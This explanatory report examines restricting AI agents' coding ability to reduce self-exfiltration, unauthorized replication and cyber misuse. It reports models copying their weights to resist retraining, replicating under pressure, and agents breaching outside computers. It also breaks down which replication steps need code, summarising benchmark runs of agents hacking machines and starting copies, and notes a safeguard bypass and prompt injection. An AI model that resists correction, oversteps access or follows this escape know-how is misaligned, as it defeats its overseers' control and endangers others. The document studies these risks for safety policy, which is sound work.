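# Restricting Autonomous Coding Ability as a Safety Measure for AI Agents

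## What does it mean to restrict an agent's coding ability?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and the tools are other programs it can use, such as a web browser or a calendar. Agents act largely by writing and running code. The skill that lets an agent repair a website or clean up a spreadsheet can also be used to break into computers, and it could help a model copy itself to machines outside its developer's control. One proposed safety measure would therefore limit or confine what an agent can do with code, without restricting its general reasoning.

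### How an agent works

*Building effective agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, describes agents as "LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The guide distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a developer fixes the order of the steps beforehand.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent software combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer,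 which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single task.

A model only produces text, and other software turns that text into actions. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) calls this software the "harness" and distinguishes it from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases on which the agent acts. Liu argues that capability belongs to the model and the harness together. In an early experiment that Liu cites, the same GPT-3.5 model's score on a set of programming problems rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when it was put in a loop that let it revise its work. That was higher than the newer GPT-4 scored in one attempt.

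### Why code is the most general tool

Codex's list of tools, as Bolin prints it, can include both a weather service, which only returns forecasts, and a shell, which is a program that passes typed commands to the operating system. The shell runs whatever command the model writes.

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), the instructions limited models acting through JSON, a structured text format, to one tool call at a time. Models acting through Python, a common programming language, could also use loops and conditions to call a tool many times, or only when an earlier result required it.

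How much an agent gains from writing code depends on the task. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks that required calling the right functions with the right values, either as JSON or in a short Python script. Scripts did at least as well for 11 of the 14 models. On a separate set of 52 tasks in which one call needs the result of another, the advantage of scripts reached 18.8 percentage points for chains of twelve or more calls. When a task needed many calls at the same time, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop some at about 70 in JSON, but issued all 100 in a script. The samples were small, and the functions were stand-ins that contacted no real service. Three OpenAI models also did far worse with scripts because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python rejects. For short tasks, fixed functions seem to work about as well as scripts.

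A shell also lets an agent acquire tools that nobody gave it. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "meta-tool" for this reason. In one of the study's chemistry tasks, a model had to predict the properties of compounds from their names alone. Its computer had no software for turning names into structures, so the model installed a suitable library and the Java software it needed, then ran it. None of the study's main tasks was a programming task, but strong models still mostly did better with a computer. GPT-5's score rose from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics, though it fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine.

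### Ability and execution

Coding ability is a model's skill at writing, reading and debugging programs. Code execution is the permission and means to run a program, which the surrounding system grants. Either can exist without the other. For example, a chatbot with no tools may write an excellent program but cannot run it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives a similar example from office work, in which Claude without tools can read an expense receipt but cannot file it.

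Conversely, an agent's skill in using a computer can grow while its access stays the same. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, the same computer as stronger models, and its mathematics score dropped from 46.0% to 32.5%. It took nearly twice as many steps as the stronger models and made little use of files or calculation. The researchers then trained it further inside that computer on general reading tasks, and it scored 53.3% with the same access.

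*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) draws a similar line between what an attacker can persuade a model to say or decide and what happens once that decision reaches the operating system. A system that refuses to carry out a manipulated model's actions stops the attack, and without such limits even a well-behaved model can do damage. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers makes a comparable distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (roughly, what its setting allows it to do) as well as its capabilities. In those terms, coding ability is a capability and code execution is an affordance.

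What should count as code is less obvious. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes configuration files, tests and tool definitions along with ordinary programs. By this definition, almost every agent depends on code, so banning code would effectively ban agents. For safety purposes, it is more useful to distinguish between writing new instructions for a computer to run and choosing among operations that a developer wrote in advance. This distinction is not always clear, because many office tools accept spreadsheet formulas and database queries, which are small programs.

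### Four points of restriction

A developer can restrict an agent's coding ability through the model's training, the requests that reach it, the tools it gets, and the environment where its programs run.

A training-level restriction withholds or removes a skill from the model itself, for instance by leaving relevant material out of the training data. The restriction is part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so copies of the model have it too. It doesn't change the agent's permissions, so an agent with a shell can still run programs that other people wrote, even if it writes code badly. Developers also need to check that the skill is gone, which requires capability elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate its ability. The EU code requires this effort, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for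 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists additional tools, further training and better prompts among the methods. Experiments are needed to determine how cleanly developers can remove coding ability while keeping general reasoning.

A request-level restriction leaves the model's coding ability intact but screens how it is used. A classifier, which can be a separate model or a probe of the main model's internal activity, flags certain kinds of requests or activity. The system then blocks a flagged request or sends it to a weaker model, called a fallback. Anything the classifier misses proceeds with the model's full coding ability and all the agent's permissions.

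A tool-level restriction gives the agent a few fixed functions instead of a general way to run code. Liu recommends this kind of limit as "least privilege", which means that an agent should have only the access its task needs. The restriction doesn't reduce the model's coding skill. The model can still write a program in its answer, and a person can copy and run it.

An environment-level restriction lets code run but limits the files, network access and credentials (passwords and keys) it can use. It usually relies on a sandbox, an isolated place to run code, such as a container (a walled-off part of an operating system) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer). Egress control also limits which outside addresses the code may reach. These measures don't reduce the agent's ability to write code or run it inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts training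 and classifiers, which shape what an agent tends to do, with the environment, which sets a hard limit on what it can reach. But that limit covers only what runs inside the environment. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell that Codex supplies, while tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

### An agent that reconciles invoices

Suppose a company asks an agent to check 400 supplier invoices against its payment records and list any that are unpaid, paid twice or paid in the wrong amount. The agent has a shell, Python, a browser and permission to install packages (bundles of ready-made code). Without restrictions, it would probably install a package that extracts text from PDF files, write and run a matching script, and fetch missing invoices from the suppliers' websites. The same access would also let it read other files on the machine, download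 unrelated software and upload the company's records to an outside address.

| Restriction | Write a matching script | Run a program | Install a package | Send records outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Badly or not at all | Yes, if someone else wrote it | Yes | Yes |
| Requests | Yes, unless flagged | Yes, unless flagged | Yes, unless flagged | Yes, unless flagged |
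| Tools | Yes, but only as text | No | No | Only through a supplied function |
| Environment | Yes | Yes, inside the sandbox | Only from permitted sources | Only to permitted addresses |

An agent without coding skill would have to read the invoices one at a time and compare each with the records, which is slow and error-prone. But it could still install ready-made accounting software, or a ready-made hacking tool, with a single command. If the developer had removed only the skill of attacking computers, the agent could still write the matching script.

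The effect of a classifier depends on what it is meant to detect. A classifier for hacking would not flag a request about invoices, so the job would run as if unrestricted unless the agent started doing something like searching the machine for passwords. If the classifier instead detected programming of any kind, it would block the script or pass it to a weaker model, and the accounts department would notice right away.

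Fixed functions for this job might read an invoice, look up a payment, record a match and refer a doubtful case to a clerk. The browser would also have to be removed, or replaced with a function that only fetches invoices from named suppliers, because a general browser can open websites that run code for their visitors. The agent could then no longer write code to handle an unusual case, such as a supplier that prints three invoices on one page. It could still record false matches and, if one of the functions sends payments, pay the wrong supplier.

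An agent in a sandbox can still use its script. The company would copy in the invoices and a read-only version of the payment records, leave out the bank passwords, and allow connections only to the suppliers' websites and one source of software packages. The agent could still write a harmful program, but the program would have little to act on. The agent could also spoil its own results, or send records to a supplier's website if that site accepts uploads.

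### Three risks, and who acts in each

Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control. Unauthorized replication is a model setting up running copies of itself or another model without permission. It need not involve theft, since anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. In both cases the model acts, whereas in cyber misuse people use a model to attack computer systems. Such attacks often use an exploit, which is a working program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or flaw in software. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, placing cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

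A measure that works against a person misusing a model may not work against a model that misbehaves on its own, and vice versa. A sandbox around the developer's own agent does not stop an attacker who wants an exploit, because the attacker can copy the program from the model's answer and run it on a private computer. An attacker with direct access to the model can also build a different harness for it. Removing the skill, or filtering requests for it, at least targets the model's help in writing the exploit. If the model instead misbehaves during the invoice job, a filter that reads only requests will miss it, because the user's request was innocent. A sandbox would still apply, since it does not depend on anyone's intentions.

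Some cases fall between misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic lists outside attackers as a separate risk. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide instructions in the text of an invoice, and the agent might follow them. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. The supplier would then be acting through an agent whose user means no harm.

The risk of self-exfiltration also depends on where the agent runs. The software that drives Codex runs on the user's computer and connects to the model over a network. If the invoice agent has the same design, its weights are on a remote server, which it would have to break into before it could copy them. Self-exfiltration is therefore a concern mainly for agents that work inside the systems where a developer keeps its models.

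### What a restriction has to achieve

A restriction on coding is worth having if it lowers one of these risks enough to justify the useful work it prevents, and if no other measure lowers the risk as much while preventing less useful work. One alternative is to restrict the whole model, as Anthropic did when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026 because of the damage an agent built on it could do. Another is to cut the agent's permissions without restricting the model or its code, so that the invoice agent has no bank password and needs a clerk's approval for each payment.

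How much a restriction reduces the risk of cyber misuse also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. Stopping one product from writing an exploit achieves less if a freely available model will write the same exploit. The availability of other models doesn't reduce the benefit of preventing self-exfiltration in this way, because the weights at risk are the restricted model's own.

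Few studies compare these measures directly. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on execution security and found that researchers test isolation and access control against attackers but almost never against each other on a shared benchmark. Permissions are probably the strongest alternative to restricting coding ability. If a sandbox without credentials already keeps an agent from doing harm, taking away its shell access or coding skill has drawbacks and adds little safety. But if the agent can escape the sandbox, its skill matters a great deal.

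## Who wants such restrictions, and who doubts them?

The advice to keep code away from a powerful AI predates today's agents. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in TIME on 25 April 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark put it first on a "Don't-do-list". The other rules were not to connect the AI to the internet, give it a public API (an interface that lets outside programs use the model) or start an arms race.

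Tegmark called the list "conventional past wisdom" and complained that the industry had already broken every rule on it. He didn't explain how a developer might build a capable model that cannot program. He wanted more time for safety research, and he noted that neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's chief had agreed to a proposed six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4.

### Code and self-improvement

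Tegmark justifies the first rule by saying that coding "facilitates recursive self-improvement", in which an AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next. The argument comes from the mathematician Irving John Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Tegmark added that as fewer people take part in the research, each round of improvement might take weeks or hours instead of the years it takes now.

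Tegmark's main worry differs from the three risks of self-exfiltration, unauthorized replication and cyber misuse. He mentions cyberattacks, but only among the harms that AI might do before it far exceeds human intelligence. A narrow limit on cyber skills would not address his main worry, because a model that refuses every hacking request could still write the software that trains its successor.

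Developers have since moved much further from the first rule. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The evaluator METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously would have in two. According to Salvaggio, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

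Researchers disagree about what such figures mean. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, calling fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is calmer in the same article. He points out that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and says that attempts to have models improve AI systems themselves have brought minor gains. Anthropic's figure from that month falls between the two descriptions. The company said that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

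### Agents that run their own code

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (February 2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face object to something narrower than Tegmark's first rule. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model decides and how much people still decide.

| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
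| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which function to call, and with what values | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing; the system is in control |

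An agent moves from the fourth level to the fifth when it gains a general means of running code, rather than only fixed functions. The invoice agent would be a multi-step agent if it could only look up payments and record matches, and a fully autonomous one if it could run Python code. A chatbot that writes programs for a person to run would stay at the bottom of the scale. In practice, the proposal therefore resembles a tool-level restriction and would not require removing a skill from a model.

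Mitchell and colleagues argue that at the first four levels, developers can take security precautions, such as blocking communication with third parties, because they control the code that an agent can use. An agent that creates and runs new code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that complete freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control.

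The proposal is less clear about how much autonomy it would forbid. The table puts any model that "creates & executes new code" at the top level, but the introduction calls systems fully autonomous only if they do so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent whose code runs in a sandbox without network access is fully autonomous by the first definition and arguably not by the second. The first would rule out Codex and most other coding agents now in use, while the second would rule out only unconfined agents and might allow those in a well-built sandbox.

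Other researchers measure autonomy by how much control a person keeps, not by whether an agent writes code. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey from September, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although agents that write and run code were common by then. One scale in the survey runs from AI as a tool, with a person fully in control of the task, to AI that works without human involvement. By that measure, an agent that writes many scripts but waits for approval before each one has little autonomy.

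Mitchell and colleagues based their conclusion on a review of products, news reports and research. They considered how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, change as an agent gains autonomy. They did not measure how often agents cause harm with and without code execution. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although by their own analysis assistance and efficiency improve at higher levels of autonomy when systems are accurate. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people caught the error by checking other warning systems. The example supports keeping people in charge of grave decisions, but it is barely relevant to whether an agent should be able to run a script.

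They also argue that people should keep some control even over a general AI that might help with problems such as climate change and hunger, a possibility others cite as a reason for full autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, with reliable ways to override them and methods to verify that they stay within their limits.

### Limiting reach, checking users and shaping goals

The main argument for limiting what an agent can reach, rather than its coding skill, is that a network rule enforced outside the agent also applies to code that nobody foresaw. If none of the agent's programs can contact an outside machine, the developer does not need to predict every program it might write. This answers part of the worry about unforeseen breaches.

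In August 2026, OpenAI set stricter limits on what models in its research systems could reach and do, because one that it had not yet released had got into outside computers while the company was testing its hacking skills, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. The incident shows that OpenAI's earlier limits were too weak for at least one model. Researchers in AI control, who study how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developers, treat limits on what the model can reach as one safeguard among several.

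Another approach makes access depend on who the user is. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Removing the skill from the model would have taken it from those partners too. Programmes that verify users extend this approach to more people, but they do little about a model that misbehaves while working for a trusted customer.

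Some of the reasoning in Tegmark's article supports focusing on a model's goals instead of its skills or surroundings. Tegmark argues that a superintelligent AI would probably endanger people because it was competent and had goals that conflicted with theirs, just as people wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it. If so, restrictions on code would at best delay the danger, and the lasting solution would be to give the AI goals that do not lead it to seek power or copy itself.

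*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's propensity to copy itself from its capability to do so. It cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. It also cites work by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that they would be replaced. These results show that developers cannot assume a model will never try to copy itself, though both came from arranged situations and so don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.

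Developers can combine several approaches. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and also used classifiers and later analysis of misuse.

### What safety frameworks track

Many developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's framework, notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

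OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Coding is not a separate category, though it contributes to the last two. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites evidence including expert assessments and significant advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity". Better coding thus contributed to OpenAI's judgment that Astra might reach the critical cyber threshold.

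A model that crosses a threshold keeps its skill but gets more protection around it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, a "high" rating for cybersecurity requires security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. Large-scale use inside the company probably also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI had not yet specified what a "critical" rating would require. Sixteen months later it faced that case with Astra, and by 18 August it was preparing a new version of the framework.

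Autonomy has become less prominent as a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's revised framework put a model's attempts to replicate itself or prevent its shutdown among new "research" categories. Air and colleagues point out that replication therefore no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication. The company downgraded this capability to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in version 3.0, in February 2026. After several further revisions, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

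### The US government's withdrawal of whole models

In June 2026 the US government responded to a concern about one skill by restricting two entire models. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers who used Fable 5 for translation or accounting lost access, as did those who used it for security work. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

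The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the known findings were minor. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all releases of leading models, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

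Anthropic then tested whether the disputed behaviour required Fable 5. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. Someone might still have been able to use a similar bypass to get more dangerous help.

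The solution, a new classifier trained by Anthropic, was narrower than the original order. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the risk that the models might fall into the wrong hands.

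The German broadcaster DW reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice. As of 13 October, the administration had not published the framework behind the arrangement, so it was unclear which models it covered.

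### Where the positions part

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much useful work to give up for safety. Others are about facts:

- Can a developer remove coding ability and keep general reasoning? If not, Tegmark's first rule amounts to a ban on powerful AI. The proposal by Mitchell and colleagues would survive, because it concerns only what an agent may run.
- Does running its own code put an agent beyond human control, even inside a sandbox? The broad definition in Mitchell and colleagues' table implies that it does. Advocates of confinement need evidence that outside limits still work when the code is unforeseen.
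- Do barriers hold as agents become better programmers? If they weaken, developers will have to limit skill as well as reach, at least for the most capable models.
- How much does a restricted model add to what attackers can already get? The US government treated one bypass as grounds for withdrawing two models, while Anthropic found the same abilities in older ones.
- Can developers tell a defender from an attacker? Access by user depends on this, and Anthropic could not even check nationality quickly enough to comply with the June order selectively.
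- Does AI-written code lead to large advances in AI, or mostly to faster routine work? Aguirre expects the former, and Thickstun has so far seen mainly small improvements.
- Can training give a model goals that hold up under pressure? In 2023 Tegmark wrote that researchers had no trustworthy plan for aligning superintelligence. Without one, relying on a model's goals in place of barriers would be a gamble.

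## Which steps of self-exfiltration and replication need code?

A limit on coding can stop a model from copying itself only if some necessary step depends on code, and many steps don't. A model's weights are files, and administrators move large files between computers with standard commands. Renting a computer to run the copy takes an account and a means of payment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench around four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy running on it, and keeping access to it. Counting the transfer of the weights separately makes five. Self-exfiltration is complete once the weights have been moved, while replication also requires a working copy. The order can vary, because the weights need somewhere to go before they can be moved.

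The table compares the least that published tests have required at each stage with circumstances that could call for new code.

| Stage | Least that tests required | When new code might be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | A file search or a download | Breaking into a developer's servers |
| Moving them | Ordinary file copying | Getting past network limits |
| Computing power and money | An account, an identity check and a purchase | Breaking into someone else's machine |
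| Starting a copy | Installing and configuring existing software | Adapting a large model to unsuitable hardware |
| Keeping it running | A standard background job | Surviving efforts to remove it |

### Separate tasks and complete runs

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. These figures are averages over separately scored tasks, so they don't mean that a model had a 60% chance of completing the whole process. A real attempt would require several actions in sequence without detection, and the tasks are simplified versions of those actions. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate.

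Pan and colleagues tested complete replication runs. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of trials, but it had direct access to the machine that would receive the copy. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged that these results were weak evidence for autonomous replication and that RepliBench's were weak evidence against it, so they rated the evidence overall as "Speculative". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and some of the strongest results came later.

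In May 2026, Air and colleagues, of the safety group Palisade Research, added hacking to the process. They told an agent to break into a second machine, copy a model and its agent software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The agents worked without human help, and the software approved all their commands automatically. The table gives the number of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

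| Model | Runs | Broke in | Copied weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

Success rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These rates leave out refusals, which makes sense for measuring ability but makes some models look more dangerous than they were in practice. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all its runs.

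Claude Opus 4 already broke into every target, and its successors improved mainly at copying the weights and getting the copy to work. These later stages involve little new programming, so a restriction aimed only at exploits would not have covered most of this improvement.

### Obtaining and moving the weights

In this experiment the weights were already on a machine that the agent controlled, so the agent only had to find the right files. The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights because their own were on their developers' servers. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another model on a hacked machine, not how well it can steal its own weights.

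In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent noticed that the weights were public and decided on its own to download them from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For an open-weight model, a download can therefore replace both of the first two stages, and removing the agent's coding ability does almost nothing to prevent the download.

Proprietary weights are harder to obtain. An agent would need to break into protected servers, misuse access it already had, or persuade an employee to help. Breaking in could take a lot of coding and hacking skill, but none of these tests had an agent try to get past the security around a leading developer's weights.

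Moving the weights mostly required managing a long file transfer. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and the agents transferred it with several ordinary file-copying programs. Even so, Opus 4 found the files in 35 runs but copied them in only eight. When open-weight models failed after breaking in, it was usually because the transfer timed out or the model's context window (the amount of text it can work with at once) filled up. Restricting an agent's ability to write programs would not affect either problem, although an agent that is bad at reading error messages might recover from them less often.

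Outside experts doubt that an agent could copy a full language model across a network unnoticed. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that, unlike a small computer worm, a model's hundreds of gigabytes would create suspicious traffic on a monitored network. Air and colleagues reply that organisations running AI models routinely make large transfers, and that a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes. Both can be right, since an AI company might see many such transfers in a day, while an accounting firm would have good reason to investigate one. In either place, egress control addresses this stage more directly than a limit on coding does.

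### Getting computing power and money

A model can pay for computing power or take it, and one of these routes depends on code much more than the other.

RepliBench covers the route in which an agent pays for computing power. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. People do both in a web browser without programming. An agent could also avoid the identity check by persuading a person to open the account. AISI found in the third quarter of 2025 that the five best models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages. AISI doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, so the published results don't show how much code the agents wrote.

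A single graphics processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, according to Air and colleagues. Because these sums are small, identity checks and payment controls are more relevant barriers here than limits on code. The largest proprietary models need far more hardware, which costs more to rent and is easier to notice.

Taking over a machine depends much more on coding and hacking ability, because the agent has to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. Air and colleagues made this part easy. Each target ran one web application with one simple vulnerability and had none of the firewalls or intrusion detection a real company might use. The application also stored login details for the machine itself, which real ones rarely do. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares many of the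 test environments to "soft jelly" and expects far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure it had a suitable graphics processor. Few servers on the internet have one, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding a suitable, vulnerable machine. Removing the agent's hacking skill would make this route much harder, but an agent with money could still rent a machine.

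### Starting a copy and keeping it running

To start a copy, an agent installs existing software that runs models, adjusts the settings to the machine and checks that the model answers. The agent doesn't have to write a new program, but it may have to do a lot of debugging. Opus 4.5 started the software in 26 runs and got an answer in six, while Opus 4.6 got one in 29 out of 34. Debugging is part of coding ability, so a model with weaker general programming skills might well fail at this stage. A person could make it easier by supplying an installation script.

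On some systems, an agent can start another copy of itself with one command. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, placed agents on a cluster, a group of machines whose management software starts and stops copies of a service on request. An agent could add a copy of its own service by requesting a higher number of copies. The experiment provides little evidence about moving weights, because the proprietary models stayed on their developers' servers. A new "copy" of Claude was another instance of the service that used Claude.

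The last stage can also be simple if nobody is trying to remove the copy. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, gave eight models five command-line tasks:

- copying the agent's own code or program file into the folder where it was working
- starting a new process, which could be a harmless command
- leaving a hidden process running in the background
- scheduling a program to restart at intervals
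- copying the code into a neighbouring container

The models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations (65%). Most of these tasks need only a standard command or two. The containers had about 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space, far too little to hold a leading model's weights, so the agents copied small programs rather than themselves. The benchmark doesn't test whether agents can get money or computing power.

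*SOCK*'s overall scores are hard to interpret. They reward speed and low resource use as well as success, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first after passing two. The benchmark can give an agent either an unrestricted shell or a few specialised tools. Comparing the two would directly test a tool-level restriction, but the published results don't include that comparison.

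AISI found that models in 2025 struggled to start copies of themselves and keep access to them. The 2026 results suggest rapid progress on starting copies. In one of Air and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a single prompt on its first machine to three others, in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine and set up its successor, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the run, so it doesn't show how long the copies would have survived if someone had tried to shut them down.

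Anthropic published its own replication tests in October 2026. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps. It also reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, struggled to finish. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below that size, finished a third of its runs in the May experiment, so results seem to depend heavily on the test. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic expects that small models may be only months away from copying themselves on small devices. If so, the shortage of suitable machines would protect against replication much less than it does now.

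### Ability and inclination

Most of these experiments measure whether a model can replicate when someone tells it to. In December 2025, AISI reported no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated more broadly that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

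The broader statement is now out of date. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given agents in such tests internet access and turned off some safety filters. The incident weakens any assurance based on how well agents behaved in earlier tests, though it doesn't show that models try to copy themselves.

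Some experiments have led models to attempt self-exfiltration by giving them a motive. Air and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The gap suggests that the model's inclination to exfiltrate itself depended on the situation.

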